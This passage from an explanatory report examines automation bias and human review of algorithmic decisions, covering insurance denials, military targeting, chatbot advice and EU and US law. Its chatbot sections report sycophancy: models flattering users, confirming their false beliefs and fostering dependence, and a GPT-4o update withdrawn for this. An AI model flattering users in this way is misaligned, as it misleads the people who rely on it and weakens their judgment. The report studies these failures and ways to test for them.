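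For a patient with a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average of an employee's cases, she could let one patient stay longer than forecast only if others left earlier. Either way, she had a reason to agree with the forecast that was unrelated to the patient, so she might have followed it without believing it, like Poland's job centre clerks.

The target would also make the software look more accurate than it was. People recover at different speeds, so even a very good forecast should often be wrong by several days. If nearly every stay ended within hours of the forecast, the most likely explanation would be that the forecast had determined when coverage stopped. A manager who compared forecasts with actual stays would then be measuring how closely coverage decisions followed the forecasts.

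The same month, the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, in a case named after one of the patients, Gene Lokken. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment and knew that it had an error rate of 90%. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Of 10,000 denials, that would mean about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The 90% figure doesn't show whether the other 9,980 denials were much sounder, or were just as bad but affected people too ill to fight them. It also isn't the software's error rate, because an appeal tests the denial rather than the software's output.

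In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and a court can decide whether it kept that promise without ruling on Medicare's rules. He did not find that the software had made the decisions. Under the surviving claims, human review is part of what the company sold its members, so the court could have to examine evidence of how much judgment its staff exercised.

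### Twenty seconds for a target

The accounts of Israeli targeting in Gaza are harder to check than any of these cases. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews in *+972 Magazine* with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

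Officers told Abraham that early in the war they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. One described having "zero added value as a human" apart from giving a stamp of approval. The officers also said that an earlier sample check had found the system wrong in about 10% of cases.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and called such systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It said its analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's directives.

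These accounts conflict directly over what the software does. They may conflict less over the human check, because the army was describing what its rules require and the officers were describing what they did. A 20-second check can happen in an office whose rules require independent examination, as the departments in the Post's investigation show. Still, the evidence for the short checks comes from six anonymous people whom one journalist interviewed. Their agreement lends the claim some support, but outsiders can't compare their accounts with any log of decisions, and the practice may have varied between units or over time.

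If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Confirming that the target is a man would catch cases where the system had marked a woman, but not cases where it had marked a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone. An officer would need to look at the underlying intelligence to find those errors, and 20 seconds is not long enough to do that.

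The number of people to check explains some of the pressure to check quickly. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 people in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work. To examine each person properly in the same total time, an army would need about 90 times as many officers, or far fewer targets.

The interviews do not show how many of the people Lavender marked died in strikes, or whom the army would have attacked without it. Slower methods might have produced fewer targets, or commanders might have accepted weaker intelligence to keep up the pace. To find out, investigators would need the army's records of individual strikes, including what each officer saw and how long the review took.

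## Chatbots as advisers: user reports, conversation logs and developers' rules

A risk score estimates one outcome in a fixed format, so its makers can test it on past cases and publish an error rate. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude has no fixed task. An insurance reviewer might ask it to summarise a patient's file, judge whether the patient is ready to go home, and then draft the refusal letter. The chatbot could summarise files very well but predict recoveries badly, and the reviewer is unlikely to find an error rate for her exact question.

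A chatbot also gives paragraphs of reasons for its answer and replies to objections, whereas COMPAS printed three bars. This is how a chatbot misled so many specialists in the experiment by Barrit and colleagues. The user sees only what comes up in the conversation. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts for three tasks of increasing complexity. The chatbot made the work feel less demanding overall and sped up the easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks got harder, and neither interface consistently led to more accurate decisions. On complex decisions, people still benefited from having the data laid out for inspection.

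The biggest difference may be that a chatbot's answer can depend on what the user seems to want to hear, whereas COMPAS gives the same score whoever runs it. Language models tend to agree with users or flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy.

Suppose the reviewer is 60% sure that the patient can go home and asks for a second opinion. A neutral adviser would agree with her in 90% of the cases where she is right and 20% of those where she is wrong, so its agreement should raise her confidence to 87%. A flattering chatbot would agree in 95% of the cases where she is right and 70% of those where she is wrong, so its agreement should raise her confidence only to 67%. If she mistakes the chatbot for a neutral adviser, she will be 20 points too confident and will believe she has consulted a second source, though the chatbot has mostly repeated her own view.

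Flattery is harmful when the person is wrong and the AI agrees with her. The usual measures of reliance, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, would miss this because they count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagree about the right answer. A count of changed decisions would miss it too, because her answer never changes.

### What users say about checking

In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

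These are percentages of people, not of decisions, so someone who once pasted an unread summary into an email counts the same as someone who never checks a legal citation. Skipping the check on a trivial task may also be sensible. The figure for mistakes includes only those that somebody noticed, so the least careful users may report the fewest.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 knowledge workers about particular pieces of work and collected 936 examples. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Workers also said their effort had shifted from gathering information to verifying it. The survey can't establish that trust in AI makes people think less, because an easy task could make someone both confident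 in the AI and disinclined to think hard.

More recent answers sound cautious. The decision-makers studied by Figliè and colleagues did not prefer to base later decisions on the chatbot alone. They stated this intention after a short test, and the researchers distinguish it from actual later behaviour.

Self-reports of checking are weak evidence, even when people answer honestly. "Checking" might mean opening the source, rereading the answer for tone, or asking the same chatbot whether it is sure. People also can't report an influence they didn't notice. In Barrit's study, most physicians who made harmful choices reported nothing unusual about the model that had steered them. And workers whose employers require human review have an obvious reason to say they do it.

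### What conversation logs show

Studies of conversation logs examine what people typed, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. The largest study of this kind is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models rather than people read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of three ways a user might lose control of their own judgment. They then grouped similar conversations and had a model summarise each group.

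| What the chatbot might distort | Most common pattern | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's beliefs about the facts | Flattering confirmation of what the user already believed | 0.048% |
| The user's judgments of right and wrong | Verdicts on other people's character | None found |
| The user's decisions and actions | Complete scripts, ready to send | 0.018% |

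The grades measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows whether a user ended up with a false belief or acted against her own values. The last column counts the rarer cases with some sign of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. Some people who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude later told it things like "it wasn't me".

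Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but under 1% of those about software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of all use.

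The study also graded how dependent users were on Claude. The lowest grade describes a user for whom "AI is one tool among many resources" and who functions normally without it. At the other end were people who asked whether to shower or eat first. By this measure, the claim that AI is only one input among many fits the great majority of these consumers, as far as one conversation can show.

Conversation logs omit most of the other inputs to a user's decision, which seriously limits what researchers can learn from them. A user who replies "perfect, I'll send this" may show the draft to her sister first, and one who argues with every suggestion may still follow the chatbot's advice the next morning. The researchers looked at each conversation in isolation, so they regard their counts of actual harm as a lower bound.

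The grading is also fairly rough. Opus 4.5 came within one level of the human grade more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level for every conversation except the severe ones. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

More important for decision support, the study did not measure over-reliance. Nobody checked whether Claude's answers were right, and a user who hands over a decision can get a better result. The low rate for software also doesn't show that programmers check the chatbot's code. A programmer who pastes in faulty code without reading it has over-relied on the chatbot, but her case would hardly affect the rates in a study of distorted beliefs and values. The study also covers only one company's consumer product, so its rates can't be assumed to hold for a hospital or an insurer.

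A separate analysis of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was too gradual for a release to explain all of it. The kind of person who rates conversations may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people may give ratings to complain about them, which would make moderate and severe cases a larger share of the rated conversations.

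### Why flattery persists

In the conversations that risked distorting someone's beliefs, Claude was far more likely to endorse what the user already thought, or to give a precise answer to something nobody could know (such as what an ex-partner was feeling), than to make things up, which it seldom did. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, rarely testing whether it was true.

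Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion also got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but stayed above it where they showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Users therefore seem to rate harmful conversations favorably unless they notice the harm.

This matters because developers use human preferences to train chatbots. They train a preference model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite bad answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select the highest-scoring ones. These were about as likely to take over the user's judgment as answers picked at random. The preference model pushed Claude towards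 this behaviour less strongly than raw ratings might suggest, but did little to correct it.

Ratings and conversation logs can't show that flattery causes people to rely on a chatbot more, since people who want to defer may seek flattery out. Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in two experiments with 1,604 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Participants who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A detective who asks a chatbot whether his case against a suspect looks strong is asking much the same sort of question, although a quarrel with a friend is very different from a sentencing decision.

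### What developers say their models should do

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026), a critique from a rival developer, quotes Anthropic's statement that the document "directly shapes Claude's behavior" through training. Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people or foster dependence that isn't in their genuine interest. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic also describes something very close to calibrated trust. It compares trust in AI with trust in a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which is appropriate when the source is reliable and the trust responds to how reliable it is.

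The standard is sensible but hard for a chatbot to apply. Claude usually can't tell whether the reviewer would, on reflection, endorse her reliance, because she may not know how often it is wrong about patients like hers. The conversations in *Who's in Charge?* took place the month before Anthropic published the constitution, so they can't show whether it works.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI wrote that the assistant should not flatter users or always agree with them, and that the facts in its answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. It should express uncertainty when this would affect what the user does. Later that year, OpenAI added guidance discouraging behaviour that could make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. The rule about phrasing is the most useful to outsiders because anyone can test it by asking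 the same question in two ways.

Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, and its overriding objective is that humans keep meaningful control over AI. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft was not yet training its models on these principles. It planned to revise them towards the end of the year, after a public consultation, and to use them from 2027.

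KIRO 7's *Microsoft's new 'Humanist AI' rules ban weapons, demand human control* (2026) quotes Microsoft's promise, in the draft rules, that humanist AI "is built to support people, not to replace them". But keeping people in control doesn't by itself prevent over-reliance. Even if a model never evades oversight and always accepts being switched off, its user can still approve everything it recommends and never use the control she has.

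Microsoft also has guidance for people who design products around its models. *Responsible AI* tells them to put a disclaimer on all AI-generated responses and recommend that users verify the output. A disclaimer that appears on every answer, right or wrong, will probably do as little as the Loomis cautions did. The guidance also calls for designers to state which sources the AI draws on, which at least gives users a place to start checking.

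### From rules to conduct

Rules about reliance help only if they change what users see on the screen. The table shows how four kinds of conduct that would fit these documents apply to the insurance reviewer's question about whether a patient can go home.

| Conduct | What the reviewer would see | Evidence from experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving the grounds | The notes behind the answer, with links | Good where users can check the grounds against the problem, poor where they can't |
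| Naming what would change the answer | "A fall in the past week would reverse this" | Little direct evidence |
| Asking for her view first | "What do you think, and why?" | Fewer wrong answers accepted, but more right ones rejected |
| Declining to pick | The evidence for and against discharge | One favourable result and one unfavourable |

Giving the grounds for advice has the best support, mainly from the maze experiments, but the risk is that the chatbot chooses which notes to cite.

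Having the chatbot name what would change its answer is promising because it gives the reviewer a fact she can look up. Vardi and Sedoc's tests could supply such facts because they show which added details reverse a recommendation. On 40 questions that experts had sorted in advance by how widely the right recommendation should hold, average grades followed the experts' order for all six models, significantly so for five. This result is evidence about the grades, not about users' decisions. Ghosh and colleagues found that asking people to work out what would happen if a key step changed did not reduce over-reliance, so the chatbot may need to name the fact itself.

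Asking for the user's view first could backfire with a chatbot, which may change its answer to agree with the user. The simulated AI in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues could not do this, because it gave the same suggestion whatever the participant had answered. A designer could avoid the problem by having the model produce its answer before it receives the user's, and then showing both.

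### When hedging makes advice worse

All of this assumes that users rely on chatbots too much. When a model is much more accurate than its user, hedging every answer can do more harm than good, because it leads the user to rely on their own weaker judgment.

Anthropic's constitution treats needless caveats as a failing. In the Model Spec, OpenAI ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The order seems right, but it doesn't settle when a chatbot should hedge, because that depends on how much better each outcome is than the next.

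Suppose the five outcomes in OpenAI's ranking are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. If the model has a probability p of being right, a confident answer scores 4p − 2 on average and a hedged one 2p − 1, so the model should sound confident whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a confident wrong answer instead loses 10 points, as it might in a hospital, a confident answer scores 12p − 10 on average, and the model should hedge unless it is at least 90% likely to be right. Both policies are consistent with OpenAI's ranking, so a chatbot used for both pub quizzes and clinical advice would need to identify the setting to choose between them.

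The objection is therefore stronger against blanket hedging than against hedges placed where the model is likely to be wrong, where it is weak. It is still unclear how well models can place such hedges, since their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well.

### Testing for over-reliance before release

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had become too flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account, explains that users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of OpenAI's release checks specifically tested for flattery, and the company released the update because the numbers were favourable. It also thought a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the flattery.

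Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that developers should make measuring over-reliance central to how they study and deploy language models. Part of this is easy and requires no participants. A developer can put the same question to a model three times, from a user who favours one answer, a user who favours the other and a user with no stated view, and count how often the answer changes. This test would catch much of the flattery.

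It would not reveal what people do with the answers. To find out, a developer would have to assign people at random to the old model, the new one or no model, and give them questions with known answers. Reliably detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in how often users accept wrong answers would take about 390 wrong answers per model, by a standard calculation. If each model is wrong 5% of the time, that means nearly 8,000 answers per model. Developers can save effort by choosing questions the model gets wrong, but then they learn little about how people behave when errors are rare.

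Such a test should also report how often people reject right answers, because otherwise a model that hedged everything would pass. It should include questions on which participants start with a wrong answer and tell it to the chatbot, since flattery does harm in those cases.

An hour-long test will still miss habits that take weeks to form. This is a particular problem with agents, which are chatbots that carry out tasks and ask a person to approve some of the steps. If an agent makes 60 requests a day and one in 200 would do harm, its user meets a harmful request about once every three working days, after approving some 200 harmless ones. Bainbridge's plant operators had much the same job. A developer could test for such habits by planting a few bad requests in the work of volunteers who had used the agent for a month, and counting how many they stopped.

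## What laws require of the human reviewer

Lawmakers and courts have taken four main approaches to decisions that people make with AI's help. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. EU data-protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempts some medical software from its rules if a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. Other rules, such as those in Detroit's settlement on facial recognition, forbid officials to act on a tool's output without independent evidence.

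The table shows what each approach assumes about the reviewer and how far it meets the three conditions that human review needs to catch a tool's errors.

| Approach | Assumption about the reviewer | Independent evidence | Right weight for the output | Time, authority and incentive to disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 14 | She can resist automation bias if she knows about it | Not required | She must be able to understand the system's limits | Covers authority, but not blame or caseload |
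| Data protection, Article 22 | Her involvement protects people if it is real | Not required | Not covered | Formal authority is not enough |
| FDA exemption | She will use her own judgment if she can see the basis for the advice | Not required | Developers should supply test results | Excludes urgent decisions, but doesn't cover caseload or blame |
| Independent-evidence rule | She may not spot an error by looking at the output again | Required | Not covered | Removes the option of acting on the output alone |

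### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in education, credit scoring and criminal proceedings, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. The people who oversee such a system must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override that output or decide not to use it.

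Article 14 does not apply yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a private lender could keep using an unchanged scoring system indefinitely. Existing systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

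Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to make overseers aware of automation bias. But the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls many of the causes, such as workload and training. The Act separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should include making them aware of automation bias, though the Act does not explicitly say so.

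A provider might try to comply with Article 14 just by displaying a notice. In the experiments on warnings, notices like the Loomis cautions did not make people's decisions more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice with no effect would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Their reading is sensible, but courts have not yet had to rule on it.

Proving a breach would also be hard. One wrong decision rarely shows that an overseer was biased, and people may disagree about which decisions were wrong. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool promises it will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The tool then picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. An overseer might still judge the shortlist fair, and she would have to follow EU discrimination law rather than the maker's threshold. A regulator would struggle to prove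 that she had over-relied on the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier expect such cases to depend on expert witnesses, who could look for signs such as very short review times.

A provider worried about fines could make its system flag its output as uncertain so often that overseers reject much of its good advice. The resulting errors would harm the deployer and the people it makes decisions about. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate such errors to keep people in control. That choice is hard to defend to a patient whose doctor has overruled the system's correct diagnosis.

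The claim that AI is only one input can help a provider avoid Article 14. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, including some that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can over-rely on a tool even if its maker meant it only to support them. However, the Act as adopted in 2024 does not allow this exemption for systems that profile individuals, as COMPAS does.

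### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or based on the person's consent. An organisation might hope to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each decision.

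In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* on a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA supplies the score and a bank decides whether to lend. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

The court relied on the German court's description, in which a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes another reason, which is that companies could get round Article 22 and leave consumers without its protection if only the bank's final step counted as a decision.

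The CJEU did not outlaw credit scores but sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed them, according to the law firm Michalsons. But the CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the individual does not invoke it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains.

In Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the judge's account of how little the score had influenced him. The CJEU looked at what usually happened to people with low scores. The CJEU's test is better because a bank can't pass it just by saying that its staff considered other things. On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, a decision can count as automated even if an employee had real power to decide otherwise, and even if everyone had complied with the AI Act's oversight rules.

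However, a high refusal rate alone doesn't show that the score influenced the bank's staff, who might have refused most of the same applicants without it. A bank could also try to avoid Article 22 by approving some low-scoring applicants at random, which would not improve its decisions.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends a stricter approach in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, it advises the organisation to presume that the process is automated and apply safeguards as if the tool were acting alone. This is practical advice, not an interpretation of the law. An organisation that disagreed with the presumption could test it by having staff decide a random sample of cases without the tool.

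Article 22 limits when an organisation can use a human reviewer's presence as a defence. It does not give the reviewer independent evidence or help her decide how much weight to give a score.

### Software whose basis a doctor can review

In American medicine, a clinician's ability to check software can take the place of a regulator's check. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, software is exempt from the FDA's rules on medical devices if it meets four criteria:

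- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- Its intended purpose includes letting her "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Software that reads mammograms therefore remains a device however well it explains its results.

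The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's non-binding interpretation of these criteria. The FDA published it on 6 January 2026 to replace guidance from 2022, then reissued it on 29 January. Two law firms compared the 6 January version with the earlier guidance, in Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The main changes were:

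| Issue | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single recommendations | Software had to offer a list of options | The FDA will not enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Risk scores | Ruled the software out | Allowed in some cases, such as future heart risk, but not risk in the next 24 hours |
| Urgent decisions | Excluded under the criterion on recommendations | Excluded mainly because the clinician may not have time to review the basis |

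Dropping the list requirement may do little harm, since the radiologists who saw GPT-4's ranked list of five diagnoses did not reliably consider the alternatives. But Covington notes that the FDA did not explain how developers should determine that only one option is appropriate. Developers have an incentive to conclude that their software qualifies.

The FDA excludes urgent decisions partly because, it says, automation bias increases when people have too little time to consider other information. Cooley objects that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with a single article from 2004. One article is weak support, but later experiments with radiologists and with doctors using chatbots give good reason for concern. A larger problem is that the exclusion depends on the urgency of the decision and not on the clinician's caseload, so it doesn't cover a doctor who has a week to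 choose a treatment but only two minutes to read the software's reasons.

Of the four approaches, the FDA's offers the reviewer the most help in deciding how much weight to give the output. The agency recommends that developers describe the software's data and methods in plain language, report how well it performed in studies, and identify groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or varies widely. The software should also alert the clinician if patient information is missing.

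But a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation without being able to verify the recommendation itself. If software warns that two drugs interact, she can verify the warning by looking up the interaction. The FDA's examples also include software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant. She can check the patient's details and read the studies, but she can't verify the estimate before the operation.

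The fourth criterion also concerns what the software is intended to do, and the FDA says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases". A tool could therefore qualify even if no one has measured whether doctors catch its errors. Covington adds that the agency has not directly addressed how chatbots for clinicians could meet the criteria.

### No action without independent evidence

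Detroit's settlement and the ruling in *Osorio v. Kilmer* both require more than a software match before an arrest. Rules like these can protect someone even if the officer is convinced the match is right.

The AI Act has a weaker rule for remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of facial recognition. Under Article 14, nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

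A second person looking at the same face adds much less than a different kind of evidence. Suppose software wrongly matches 100 innocent people to a suspect, and 40 of them look so much like the suspect that any officer would confirm the match. If an officer also wrongly confirms 20% of the other 60, 52 of the 100 false matches pass the officer's review.

| Check | Innocent people still under suspicion |
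| --- | --- |
| One officer | 52 |
| Two officers, judging separately | about 42 |
| One officer and an alibi check that clears 80% of innocent people | about 10 |

The second officer can't help the 40 lookalikes, because the resemblance that misled the software also misleads both officers. The alibi check clears most of them because it doesn't depend on their faces. These figures are invented, but the same thing happened in Robert Williams's case, where the examiner and the shop employee both judged the same footage the software had searched.

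A rule requiring independent evidence is harder to apply to predictions, because a judge can't check whether a defendant will reoffend. Even the separate reasons that Loomis requires the judge to give may be based on the same criminal record as the score.

The rule can stop police from acting on a false match, but it doesn't help when software misses a cancer or rates a woman in danger as low-risk, because the harm then comes from failing to act. Extending the rule to such mistakes would require doctors and police to have independent evidence before closing a case, which could take a lot of staff time. Even for arrests, the rule will sometimes protect a guilty person whom the software has correctly identified.

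### Blame and proof

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that rules on human oversight can make matters worse. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they assumed people can oversee algorithms effectively, which nobody had properly examined. The evidence suggests that people often can't. A policy that relies on human oversight therefore leaves the tool's faults in place while making it look safe enough to adopt. If the tool then harms someone, its maker and the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

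Loomis fits the first part of this argument, because the court let judges use a score that nobody had validated in Wisconsin as long as they read some cautions and gave independent reasons. The EDPS gives Australia's Robodebt system as an example of how pressures on staff can make oversight a formality. Between 2016 and 2019, the system sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the demands, but many processed them without proper review, partly because managers set targets for volume.

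The EDPS also warns against using reviewers as scapegoats. If an operator misses a critical alert, it recommends asking why the system produced an unmanageable number of alerts and why the procedures were inadequate, rather than why the operator didn't stop the failure. But reviewers can also be at fault. The detective in *Osorio v. Kilmer*, for example, allegedly broke a rule his department had already adopted.

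People can oversee algorithms to some extent. The Pennsylvania call screeners followed faulty scores less often than correct ones, and clinicians in Nairobi made fewer errors with software that left the decisions to them. But Green's objection still applies if an agency adopts a tool without knowing whether its own staff can catch the tool's errors.

Green proposes that, before adopting a tool, an agency should be legally required to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias. They doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system, and suggest a checklist based on current research instead. A checklist would be cheaper, but an organisation could complete it without learning whether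 its reviewers catch mistakes.

Airports already do something close to the full test. The EDPS describes software that inserts fictional threats into the X-ray images that security staff screen, then tells them which ones they missed. An insurer or police force could plant wrong recommendations in a trial before launch, and repeat the test later in case staff become less careful. If reviewers caught 45 of 60 planted errors, the estimated detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 86%. The organisation would also need to count the correct recommendations that reviewers rejected, and keep planted errors from affecting real people.

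Such a trial should use the organisation's own staff under their normal targets, because volunteers with no employer to please might catch errors that employees would let through. The EDPS cites a European Commission Joint Research Centre study of 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions, some with an AI's recommendations. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

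Requiring proof that oversight works could also keep agencies from using useful tools. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm, so a tool can be worth using even if its reviewers add little. The agency should then have to justify the tool by its accuracy and how it treats different groups, without claiming that human review makes it safe.

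Proof is hardest where there is no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the outcome of a legal procedure can be assessed only through another legal procedure, so no experiment could establish that a judge had given a risk score the correct weight in a sentence. A court system could still test something narrower, such as whether judges in a mock hearing notice that a defendant's score was based on someone else's arrests.
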